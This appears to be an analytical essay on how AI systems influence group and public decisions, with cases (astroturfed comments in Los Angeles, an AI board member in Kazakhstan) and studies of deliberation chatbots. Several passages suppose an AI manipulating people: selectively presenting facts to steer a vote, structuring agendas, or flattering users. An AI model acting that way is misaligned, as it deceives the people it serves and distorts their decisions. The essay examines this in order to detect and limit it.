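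The agents' votes also depended on their instructions. In a separate test with the smallest lake, agents approved their own expulsion on 91 per cent of ballots when a note stressed their duty to the community, and on 2.5 per cent when it told them to act in their own interest. Whoever writes an AI member's instructions could therefore change its vote without changing the proposed rule.

People may respond to a ballot differently than these agents did. But residents who would refuse to cut off Eli's water today might still approve a rule that cuts off any household after three breaches, even if they all expected Eli to be the first to lose water.

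## What has happened when AI entered real public and corporate decisions?

Accounts of real decisions by regulators and company boards can show who took part and how the vote went, but rarely what the same people would have decided without the AI.

### Twenty thousand messages about gas heaters

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules for gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules set targets for the share of manufacturers' sales made up of appliances that emit no nitrogen oxides, which form smog, rising from 30 per cent in 2027 to 90 per cent by 2036. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, manufacturers would have paid $100 for each gas furnace sold within the targets and $500 for each one beyond them, with smaller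 fees for water heaters. The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,490 early deaths. The board rejected the rules 7–5, then agreed 7–4 to consider milder options.

Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times traced the messages to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the investigation, adds that Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility, SoCalGas. Klink did not say who had paid for the campaign.

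Public records and agency staff confirm how many messages arrived and which company generated them, but it is still disputed whether AI wrote them and whether the people named as senders knew about them.

Despite the headline, the investigation said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using AI tools in this campaign. The company offers such tools to its clients, however. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article, explains that the platform asks people questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and uses AI to turn their answers into a personal email. It also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign.

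A resident could therefore have fully agreed with a message that an AI worded, and a person could have forged a message without AI. In 2017, years before tools like these were common, the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments about its internet rules. About 18 million were fake, and one college student had sent millions of them.

### What five replies can establish

The agency's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the people named on the messages. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

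Three out of five is 60 per cent, but five replies are too few to give a reliable estimate for 20,000 messages. Even if the five were a random sample, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of people who knew nothing would run from about 15 to 95 per cent, which is about 3,000 to 19,000 messages sent without the named person's knowledge. If the true share were 15 per cent, only about one in 40 random samples of five would include three or more such people, and if it were 95 per cent, about one in 40 would include three or fewer.

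The real uncertainty is greater because the five chose to reply. People angry about a forged message might have been more likely to answer, while people who had never heard of the campaign might have deleted the agency's email as spam. If all 167 people who did not reply had sent messages, only 1.7 per cent of the 172 would have known nothing about the campaign. If none had, the figure would be 98.8 per cent.

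The agency would need about 100 replies from a random sample to estimate the share to within 10 percentage points. At the same response rate, it would have to contact about 3,400 people, and those who replied might still not be representative.

A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, reached four people on the list, and all four denied writing. The Sierra Club supported the rules, and it isn't clear how the campaigner chose whom to contact, so these four and the agency's five don't form a random sample of nine.

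Agency staff also found messages that came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. That could be a sign of forgery, but it could also happen if a platform sent emails on its users' behalf. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written. This suggests nobody had read the message carefully, but it doesn't show whether the named sender had agreed to it.

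In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one near San Francisco, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The press release calls the messages AI-generated, but nobody had established that. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reported that by June the agency considered the messages suspect because of their language patterns and metadata, but had not definitively concluded that AI produced them.

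Investigators with legal powers could try to obtain CiviClick's records, which might show whether each named person had approved a message. After the fake comments of 2017, New York's attorney general investigated and fined companies that had impersonated millions of people. No investigation is known to have found similar impersonation in the Los Angeles case.

### Whether the messages changed the vote

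Klink said in a sponsored trade magazine article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he runs campaigns for a living, so he has a reason to exaggerate. He made a more modest claim to the Los Angeles Times, describing the messages as part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Clevinger said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If that is right, and each sender wrote once, no more than about one in 25 responded.

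People inside the agency thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the board, but the board was also under several other pressures. The US Attorney in Los Angeles had threatened to sue if it penalised gas appliances. A coalition that included SoCalGas had persuaded officials from dozens of cities to object. More than 200 people spoke at the meeting, for and against. Board members who were unhappy with the rules mostly talked about the cost to households, a main theme of the opposition campaign. That concern could have come from the messages, the city officials or the members' own electricity bills.

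The rules failed 7–5. At least two opponents would have had to switch sides for them to pass, because one switch would have produced a 6–6 tie. The messages might have changed two votes or made seven firm opponents slightly firmer, and the result would have been the same either way.

No comparable board voted on the rules without receiving the messages, and this board also faced the legal threat and the lobbying. Its other decisions are a poor comparison, because a proposal that affects about 10 million appliances would attract more lobbyists, lawsuits and emails than a routine item even without the campaign.

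Comparing several campaigns might not help either, because the known cases are unlikely to be typical. A consultant has little reason to pay for an article about a campaign that failed, and journalists are more likely to examine suspicious comments if the side that sent them won.

The messages' influence also depends on what would have happened without CiviClick. Klink might have sent the agency thousands of identical form letters instead, and the board might have given those some weight too. If Clevinger is right that the campaign used no AI, then AI had no influence on the vote, even if the messages determined the outcome.

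Regulators received far fewer messages in the similar case near San Francisco. Staff at the Bay Area air district recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year after dozens of emails raised concerns about its cost. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the emails, and that a business group called the Bay Area Council paid the company. The oil company Chevron, a member of the council, gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council didn't answer questions about what the money was for, so the disclosure shows a shared interest but not that Chevron paid for the emails. Ten people named as senders of comments opposing Bay Area air-quality rules told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent them. The regulators had noted local opposition, and 85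 emails may have been enough to create that impression.

### A seat on the board of Kazakhstan's wealth fund

In September 2025, Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds many of the country's largest companies. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and analyses the board's decisions since 2008 along with regulations and other documents. It supposedly has its own vote. Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), calls it a digital independent board member with voting rights. News reports abroad repeated this claim. For example, Marabai (2025) wrote in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI could vote on strategic and financial matters.

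The board decides by simple majority, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report. From SKAI's election until 20 December, the board had six human members. If SKAI had an ordinary vote and everyone took part, its vote would have decided the outcome whenever the other six split 3–3. If each person were equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of such a split would be 20 in 64, or about 31 per cent. These splits are probably much rarer in practice, because the prime minister chairs the board and the government appoints every member.

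Kazakhstan's national railway company, which the fund owns, later described SKAI more cautiously in a draft share prospectus prepared for Hong Kong in 2026. The chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", appointed to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. It does not mention a vote, and its wording could describe either a full voting member on trial or an adviser, so the weight of SKAI's vote remains unclear.

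Samruk-Kazyna announced SKAI as an independent director, but the fund's other publications don't settle its status. *Board of Directors*, part of the fund's sustainability report, lists SKAI as one of eight members at the end of 2025. *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025), a notice from the exchange KASE, also gives a total of eight, which is correct only if SKAI is included. But the sustainability report counts just four independent directors, and four people hold that title. SKAI therefore seems to count towards the size of the board but not towards its independent members.

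SKAI attended six of the seven board meetings held after its election. The annual report lists attendance but not how anyone voted. No public record appears to show how SKAI voted or whether its vote was ever counted.

Even SKAI's attendance is hard to interpret. The board met 21 times in 2025, five times in person and 16 times by absentee vote. Seven of those meetings came after SKAI's election, so at least two of the seven were absentee votes. SKAI missed only one meeting, so it took part in at least one absentee vote, and somebody presumably had to fill in or submit its ballot.

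Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) had already questioned how that could work, because Kazakhstan's company law allows only human beings to be directors and forbids them to delegate their duties. If an employee signs SKAI's ballot, a court might treat this as delegation. It is also unclear whether SKAI counts towards the quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. If it does, SKAI could make a decision valid without affecting which side wins.

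When a shareholders' association questioned the appointment, the fund replied that a special law lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Unicase thinks this law settles who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. Unicase recommends that investors ask for written guarantees of compensation in case a court overturns a decision in which SKAI took part. Under the company law, only a shareholder, or a director who voted against the decision or was absent, can challenge such a decision. The fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so a challenge to one of the fund's decisions would probably have to come from a director.

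The official account of SKAI's first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), describes SKAI presenting financial analysis but does not describe any vote. According to the account, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 per cent in a year, from 411 to 721 billion tenge, and predicted that purchases for the year would be well above target.

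SKAI could still influence the board this way. If the other directors rely on its figures and recommendations, it may change several votes without needing one of its own. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people will write SKAI's prompts and outsiders will never learn how. Samruk-Kazyna also uses the name SKAI for a set of AI assistants it is developing for procurement, finance, investment and other work, according to an appendix to its annual report. If managers use these assistants to prepare proposals, SKAI may later judge work that shares its own blind spots, even though an independent director is supposed to catch what managers miss.

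The fund could measure some of this influence by having the human directors vote privately before and after they see SKAI's analysis. The second vote would have to come before any discussion to separate SKAI's effect from the discussion's.

At least one other AI was given such a title before SKAI. In 2014, the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures said that an algorithm called VITAL could vote on the firm's investments. In 2024, Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company gave its own system, Aiden Insight, the more limited role of observing board meetings without a vote.

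### Sorting what the public sends in

Public bodies also use AI to read what people send them. In *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung summarises a review it carried out with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The review covered 50 cases in 22 countries and identified nine uses of AI in public participation. The most widespread were translation, virtual assistants such as chatbots, and "sense-making", in which software finds patterns in large numbers of comments and summarises them.

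In Cambridge, UK, an AI tool helped analyse written responses to a public consultation in 2024 and cut the time needed by about half. In Finland the same year, the innovation agency Sitra ran a national consultation with more than 18,000 participants on Polis, which groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. These are the only two examples that the foundation's announcement describes in any detail. Their figures measure speed and turnout, not whether the consultations changed policy or whether the way the software sorted responses influenced any change.

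Suppose the residents' well becomes part of a district water scheme, and 300 people comment on a draft rule that requires meters. Eighty support it, 100 oppose it, and 120 would accept meters only if large families got a discount. Even if the AI quotes every comment accurately, it could report to officials that 67 per cent of responses favour the rule or that 73 per cent oppose it, depending on whether it counts the last group as support or opposition.

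Unlike the vote in Los Angeles, this step can be repeated, because the comments still exist. The district can have staff sort a random sample by hand, or run another tool on all 300, and compare the results. It could also ask two officials who had not worked on the rule to write recommendations, each from a different summary. A difference between the summaries would be good evidence that the choice of tool matters. A difference between the recommendations would be weaker evidence, because the officials might have disagreed anyway. Neither test would show what the elected members would have done. If the tool saves as much time as the one in Cambridge did, the district should have time for at least the first test.

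AI can also make it much easier to send comments. Planning Magazine mentions a service in the UK that automatically submits a person's objection to every housing project under review. Even if each person agreed to the objections sent in their name, officials could no longer assume that someone who objects to a project has looked at it. A tool that sorted the objections accurately would not solve that problem.

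### A robot in the discussion

AI has taken part in a few real group discussions. *AI Participants in Democracy*, by Asenbaum and Savini, describes six small-group deliberations, each with four people and a humanoid robot called Pepper. The researchers connected Pepper to generative AI, and it argued for a definite view like any other member. They then held 24 interviews, apparently one with each human participant.

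Asenbaum and Savini wanted to know how people felt about the robot and related to it. Interviews suit that purpose because people can describe discomfort or amusement that a vote count would miss, but they are weaker evidence of influence because people may not know what changed their minds. Asenbaum and Savini call the study exploratory and do not argue that robots should take part in democratic decisions.

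The study did not include comparison groups of four people without a robot, or of four people plus a fifth person who argued for Pepper's view. Even if all six groups had ended up closer to Pepper's position, they might have moved that way without the robot. It would also be useful to test the same AI speaking through a laptop, since research that Tsuchiya and Baba reviewed suggests that people can feel more pressure to conform when a machine looks more like a person.

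### When every vote is on a public ledger

Some online organisations record their decisions on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can inspect. Members usually get votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold, and many of these organisations let members delegate their votes, which could mean delegating to an AI agent. This would remove one of the obstacles in the SKAI case, because outsiders could see how the agent voted.

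Judging whether an AI delegate changed a result still requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Suppose a proposal passes by 540 votes to 460, and an AI delegate cast 100 of the votes in favour on behalf of absent members. The delegate's votes were pivotal, because without them the proposal would have failed by 440 to 460. But the absent members might have voted themselves without a delegate. If 70 of them had voted in favour and 30 against, the proposal would still have passed, by 510 to 490, and the AI would not have changed the outcome.

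Anyone could do the first recount from the ledger. For the second, researchers would have to ask the absent members how they would have voted, preferably before those members learned the result.

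## When is an AI's influence on a group undue?

A resident who has studied the leaks ought to influence her neighbours, and a meeting in which nobody influenced anybody would be pointless. An AI's influence is therefore not a fault in itself. Whether it is undue depends on authorisation, visibility and what members would accept if they understood it. Work on manipulation and democracy examines these conditions and suggests three more: whether the influence worked through people's reasons, whether each person's say stays roughly equal, and whether anyone is accountable for the result. Each of the six tests can detect a real fault, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

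### Permission and visibility

In democratic theory, power over people requires their permission, or at least a justification they can accept. *Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (2022) points out that technology has concentrated power in "unregulated and democratically unauthorised corporations". A residents' association that votes to let an AI chair its meetings has given permission, but the vote does not authorise everything the AI does as chair. For example, the members did not vote to give extra weight to whoever makes the most extreme demand, but the AI does this if it habitually looks for a figure between the extremes.

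The authorisation test can also classify harmless influence as undue. For example, Chloe might check the draft water rule with an AI on her phone, which notices that the pumping hours add up to more than 24 a day. If she reads out the correction, the others have no reason to complain, even though nobody authorised the AI to take part.

The best-known argument for the visibility test comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This explains what is troubling about the AI chair, since the residents can read all its messages without noticing the habit. But Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, shows that people can be manipulated by influence that isn't hidden. In one example he discusses, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her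 that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. The father manipulates her without hiding anything. Influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative. A patient, for example, may not notice the influence of a nurse who has no wish to conceal it and does nothing wrong.

An AI would be like the father if it ended every message by saying that a vote against meters was a vote against the neighbours' children. Labels and published transcripts would not make this behaviour acceptable.

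### Reasons, and ways around them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a common distinction between manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people genuinely endorse what they come to believe. The report adds that researchers disagree about how to separate the two in practice.

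The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains part of the difficulty. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, the term covers only things like hypnosis and subliminal messages, and leaves out guilt trips and peer pressure. Counting every appeal to something other than reason would include graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing up for a job interview. It would also include a resident's description of carrying buckets uphill last August, which appeals to her neighbours' feelings but which they ought to hear.

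A test about reasons also misses influence that changes nobody's mind. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules require her to admit him once the officer asks. The political scientist William Riker studied similar manoeuvres in politics, which he called "structuring the world so you can win". An AI chair can likewise pick the winning water rule by choosing which two rules the five residents vote on first, even though every resident votes for good reasons.

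The chair may have had no such plan. Many accounts of manipulation require an intention, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how to judge influence when no identifiable human intention explains it. Klenk answers that manipulation is careless influence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows people a reason to do what the influencer wants. On this view, a company that trained an AI to win approval, without checking how the AI won it, could be at fault even if the company meant well.

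Christiano (2022), in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, raises two objections to a similar view. People can manipulate with regret, when they would rather give good reasons but don't expect them to work. And someone who doesn't care about reasons may still give an excellent one. If a careless AI gives the residents a sound argument for meters, they needn't discard it. Carelessness seems a better reason to distrust an AI in future than to overturn a decision it has already influenced.

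### What members would accept once they knew

If the residents learn exactly what the AI did and still support the rule, their support may not show that the influence was acceptable, because the influence may have produced that support. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2021) examines the "critical theory principle" that the philosopher Bernard Williams proposed for governments. Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if that same coercive power produced the acceptance, for example by indoctrinating them through state-owned media.

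An AI chair doesn't coerce anyone, so the principle applies only by analogy, but the underlying problem is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains this problem in discussing what makes a choice a person's own. A manipulated person's later reflection may be as distorted as their original choice, and checking it by further reflection raises the same question. Some philosophers therefore also ask how the person came to hold the view.

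If an AI has summarised every complaint about the meters for a year, the residents will judge its role partly from information it selected. A better test would be to show them the original complaints before asking whether they still accept the rule.

The endorsement test can also be too strict. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, people offered less to a player merely because the screen labeled that player as AI. Residents might likewise reject a sound argument once they learned it came from an AI. Aytac argues that Williams's principle is too strict in another way. Some people accept a state's power because its power over others has become part of their own identity. Their acceptance is a by-product of the state's power, but the state has not coerced them. Similarly, a few residents might support the AI's rule out of pride that their village was the first to have an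 AI chair. Pride is a poor reason to support a water rule, but the AI hasn't wronged them.

### Equal say, and someone to answer for it

Christiano is mainly concerned with political equality. Most citizens have little time for politics, so people with the means to manipulate can take advantage of those who lack the information to resist. This threatens equality when some groups systematically manipulate others. It could happen in a village if only the larger landowners could afford the most persuasive AI delegates.

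But an AI can decide the result even while members remain equal to one another. If it shifts all five residents' views equally towards meters, none of them gains influence over the others. Benn and Lazar (2021) argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that objections to such influence are stronger when they concern its place in the structure of society than when they concern single interactions. A slight push towards meters may do little harm in one village, but the same push in a thousand villages would give one company a say in all their water rules.

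Some inequality is also harmless or even useful. The resident who studied the leaks has more influence than the others because she knows more, and a chair who prompts only the quiet members treats people differently for a good reason.

The accountability test is whether members can find a person who must explain the influence and can correct it. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a chapter by Bertsou and colleagues that compares decision-making by human experts and by AI. Both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make public decisions harder to understand and question, and can make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them.

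Yet accountability is neither sufficient nor always necessary for influence to be acceptable. A company could put its name and telephone number on an AI that plays on people's guilt, and the guilt trips would be no more acceptable. A secret ballot is designed so that voters do not have to answer to their neighbours, which protects them from pressure.

No single test settles whether an AI's influence is undue, and a group may not need one that does. According to the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, the philosopher Anne Barnhill thinks that for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the charge and asking whether it is a problem. The residents can use a failed test to find which feature to examine. For a standing rule, endorsement and accountability probably deserve extra weight, because members may discover a fault years later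 and will need someone who can reopen the question.

### A private conversation before the meeting

A group that doesn't use AI would avoid its undue influence, but could also miss some of its benefits. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* describes a trial with 1,173 people in the United States. In 391 groups of three, they discussed one of three policies by text: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

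Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them examine their view without arguing for either side. It asked what they knew, what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might think. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI, and a third set watched an unrelated video. Everyone in a group prepared the same way.

The researchers scored the messages on a discourse quality index, which includes how well people justify their claims, whether they respect counterarguments and whether they try to reach agreement. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected in writing. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the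 start, where the gain over the video was 0.38 standard deviations. Groups without opposing views showed no clear benefit.

One weakness is that the same model, Gemma 4 31B, held the conversations and scored the discussions, so the chatbot may have taught people to write in a way that the model rates highly. The researchers found the scores consistent with those of a second model and with human judgements of 108 messages. This reduces the concern, although a larger set of human ratings would be more convincing.

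The trial also measured how far people's opinions moved on a seven-point scale.

| | Chatbot | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most extreme views during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

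The chatbot made people reconsider earlier, but they did not end up further from where they began, which the researchers take as a sign that it did not systematically steer them. Equal amounts of change can't show that by themselves, because two sets of people could move equally far in opposite directions. The direction of change also did not differ between the conditions, which is more reassuring, but with only about 130 people for each policy in each condition, the trial could have missed a modest push towards one side.

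Views within groups narrowed most after the chatbot. All three reductions in the spread of views were statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that they differed in size.

The chatbot does well on the test about reasons because it mostly asked people for their own reasons, but less well on visibility because nobody in a group could see what it had asked the others. The trial measured how people argued, and none of the groups had to adopt a rule, so it doesn't show whether arguing respectfully leads groups to choose better rules.

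### Adding a missing view or looking for common ground

Other designs put the AI into the discussion. In *Consensus or Diversity?* (2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues compared how two such designs affect group polarisation, the tendency of people who lean one way to lean further that way after talking to one another. One explanation for polarisation is that a group where most people oppose meters will mainly hear arguments against them. Another is that members shift towards what they take to be the group's norm.

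The balancing AI tried to counteract this. The researchers built profiles of typical citizens from a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people. Every few minutes, the AI worked out which profile was missing from the conversation and raised arguments from that point of view, with evidence. The supportive AI summarised the conversation, pointed out common ground and suggested a compromise. Sixteen master's students, in four groups, discussed offshore wind power with one AI and compulsory home energy improvements with the other.

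With the balancing AI, most groups' average opinion moved away from the side it had started on. With the supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further towards their starting side, a result that would occur 37.5 per cent of the time if each group were equally likely to move either way. Xia and colleagues did no formal significance tests on polarisation and call their findings descriptive. They also had no groups without an AI, so the experiment can't show whether either AI was better than none.

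Even if a larger study confirmed the pattern, less polarisation would not prove that the balancing AI's influence was acceptable. The AI decides which outside opinions are missing from the group and brings them in. A public body consulting citizens might want that, but five residents choosing a rule for their own well might reasonably ask why the views of people who don't use it should count.

### Moving as an informed public would

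Both experiments left open how to judge the direction in which an AI moves people. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose comparing it with the results of deliberative polls. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Organisers poll a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the same poll again.

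Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three quarters discussed a set of the proposals with their model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to theirs about travel.

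Around 44 per cent of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations, and the association was statistically significant. The association did not appear among the people who talked about travel, so using a chatbot doesn't explain it alone. The six models had very similar effects, but all of them are now old, and newer ones might affect people's views differently.

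This is evidence in the models' favour. If they had pushed people towards one party's positions regardless of the arguments, there would be little reason to expect their effects to follow those of informed discussion. But the effects can be correlated across many proposals even when a model is consistently biased. For example, if informed discussion changed average support for four water proposals by −1, 0, 1 and 2 points, and an AI changed it by 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two sets of changes would be perfectly correlated, even though the AI had added two points to every proposal and turned a fall in support into a rise. A strong push on a single proposal could also go unnoticed among 65. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences individually, especially any that would benefit the company that made the model.

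An influence can move people in the right direction and still be illegitimate. For example, an AI could persuade residents to accept meters by inventing a figure about leaks, when honest discussion might have persuaded them too. A deliberative poll gets its authority from its procedure, which includes a representative sample, balanced materials and experts from opposing sides. A private conversation with an AI has none of these, so it lacks that authority even if it leads residents to the same conclusion a poll would have reached.

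Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may change beliefs in a very different way from deliberation. They also warn that deliberative polls are not free of bias, because somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials. An AI might sometimes do better than a poll by giving people a relevant fact that the poll left out, and the comparison would then count this against the AI.

The study is also weak evidence about groups, because every conversation was between one person and one AI. Deliberative polls tend to bring people's views closer together, and in the four polls the study used, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on an eleven-point scale. The AI conversations did not reduce that gap. Views spread out slightly after the conversations, although the difference from people who had talked about travel could be due to chance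 (p = 0.07). One possible explanation is that the models told people what they wanted to hear, which political opponents seldom do.

If each resident consulted an AI before a meeting, their views might therefore be no closer together when they arrived, or even a little further apart. The self-reflection trial suggests that a discussion afterwards could still narrow the differences, but the chatbot in that trial was told not to argue.

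### True facts, chosen for one side

The six tests give conflicting results when an AI discloses that it is an AI and says nothing false. In an invented case, the residents vote to have an AI adviser at their meeting about meters, and each of its messages is labelled as AI. Of ten relevant and equally important facts, four favour meters and six count against them. The AI accurately presents only the four in favour, and the residents vote for meters.

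The AI had permission to advise, but the residents probably didn't authorise it to argue for one side, because they would normally expect an adviser to tell them about serious disadvantages. They could see the AI and everything it wrote, but not what it had left out. A label saying "AI" would not have helped, because they still wouldn't have known how the AI chose its facts.

The hardest question is whether the AI influenced the residents through their reasons. Everything it told them was true and relevant, but the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation notes that even accurate information might manipulate people through the choice of what to include. Nutrition labels, for example, might lead shoppers to think about health instead of taste. Every adviser has to leave something out, though, so an omission alone can't make advice manipulative.

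Under Christiano's more precise condition, one party wrongfully manipulates another if it knowingly relies on a flaw in the other's reasoning that the other hasn't noticed or can't correct, and the other would have gone against the manipulator's purpose without that flaw. The residents mistakenly treat four facts as a fair sample of ten. The case meets Christiano's condition if whoever set up the AI knew this and knew that the full list would have turned the vote against meters, but not if the residents would have chosen meters anyway.

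The endorsement test can help show which is true. Someone other than the AI could give the residents the six missing facts and let them vote again. If they still choose meters, the omission did not decide the result, though they may want a different adviser next time.

All five residents heard the same four facts and kept one vote each, so they had an equal formal say. But if most of the missing facts were about higher bills for large families, those families' interests went unmentioned. Christiano counts this among the ways manipulation harms democracy, because manipulation can prevent people from appreciating one another's interests. The residents can hold the adviser accountable by dismissing it, but they may never learn whether a person chose the facts or the AI selected them because its training rewarded persuasion.

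If the missing facts would have changed the vote, the influence was undue, even though the AI told no lies and did not hide what it was. The influence would not have been undue if the association had introduced the AI as the advocate for meters, said who was paying for it, and given someone else equal time to present the other six facts. People expect an advocate to be selective, and Christiano regards political persuasion as legitimate when those involved acknowledge that their interests may conflict.

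The selection might also have been an accident, for example if the AI had found most of its information on a meter manufacturer's website. The people behind it would then be less to blame, but the residents would still have voted based on four facts out of ten, and they would have just as good a reason to vote again.

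## How can undue influence be detected and limited?

Showing the residents the six missing facts and letting them vote again works only if somebody knows what the AI left out. Otherwise, evidence of undue influence has to come from what groups decide, a record of what the AI wrote, or tests run before the AI joins a real meeting.

### Comparing groups with and without the AI

Randomly assigning groups to work with or without the AI gives the strongest evidence of its influence, but only for the model, kind of group and topic tested. The result may not hold after the developer updates the model or when a group moves on to a new question.

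In a simulation described in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), the influence of AI agents depended heavily on the topic. Eighty AI agents argued against the initial majority among 200 agents that stood in for people. On capitalism, where that majority was weak, many agents changed sides. On feminism, where it was strong, supporters mostly became neutral instead. No people took part, so the exact sizes of these shifts mean little. But the difference suggests that an AI that passes a test for undue influence on one topic, such as water meters, might still steer a debate on another, such as selling part of the land.

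Private ballots before and after the discussion show which members changed their positions and by how much. The ballots should be private because what people say aloud partly reflects pressure from the others. People also change their minds without an AI, so a shift alone is not evidence of the AI's influence. In the trial in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, people who had prepared by watching an unrelated video still moved by 0.70 points on the seven-point scale during the discussion. An association that saw a shift of that size after introducing an AI chair could not tell from the shift whether the chair had any influence.

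The opening ballot can also reduce the influence it is meant to help measure. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students conformed much less after writing down their own answers, so a test that starts with a ballot may underestimate the AI's influence on groups that don't hold one. The same effect is a good reason for groups to hold an opening ballot.

Researchers then need to compare which options win, not only how much people agree. The AI facilitators in the charity experiments appeared to move money between causes without changing how much people agreed. Choosing the comparisons in advance helps, because anyone who checks dozens of options will find some difference by chance. The analysis must also account for group members influencing one another, as Anthis and colleagues did in their statistical models of the budget discussions.

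### Reversing the AI's leaning

In a reversal test, the AI favours meters in a random half of the groups and opposes them in the other half. If 60 per cent of the first half and 40 per cent of the second adopt meters, the direction of the AI's leaning made a difference of 20 percentage points. Effects that both versions share, such as a longer discussion, cancel out.

If the AI can move groups equally far in either direction, this test also needs only a quarter as many groups as a comparison between either half and groups with no AI. The gap between the two halves is twice as large as the gap in that comparison, and the number of groups needed falls with the square of the gap.

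The test measures how far groups follow an AI that leans, but not whether the AI they plan to use has a leaning. A small gap is reassuring even about biases that nobody has found yet, while a large gap means that any bias the AI has will matter. One version may also be more persuasive because its side has better arguments, so it is worth keeping some groups without an AI for comparison.

A tester could check an AI chair that habitually splits the difference between extremes by reversing the discussion, since the chair has no side to reverse. Suppose the chair summarises one record in which four residents want about 210 litres of water a day and Eli wants 400, and another in which Eli wants only 20. If both summaries lean towards Eli, the chair is giving extra weight to extreme demands. A company could run thousands of such checks overnight without recruiting anyone. The checks would reveal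 a pattern in what the AI writes, but finding out whether groups follow it would still require an experiment with real people.

### Tracing whose proposals survive

Chen and colleagues traced the words in the final descriptions back to the members who used them early on. A residents' association could do something similar with the drafts of its water rule, but the wording of a clause doesn't always show whose idea it was. An AI may have written most of a clause that was Chloe's idea.

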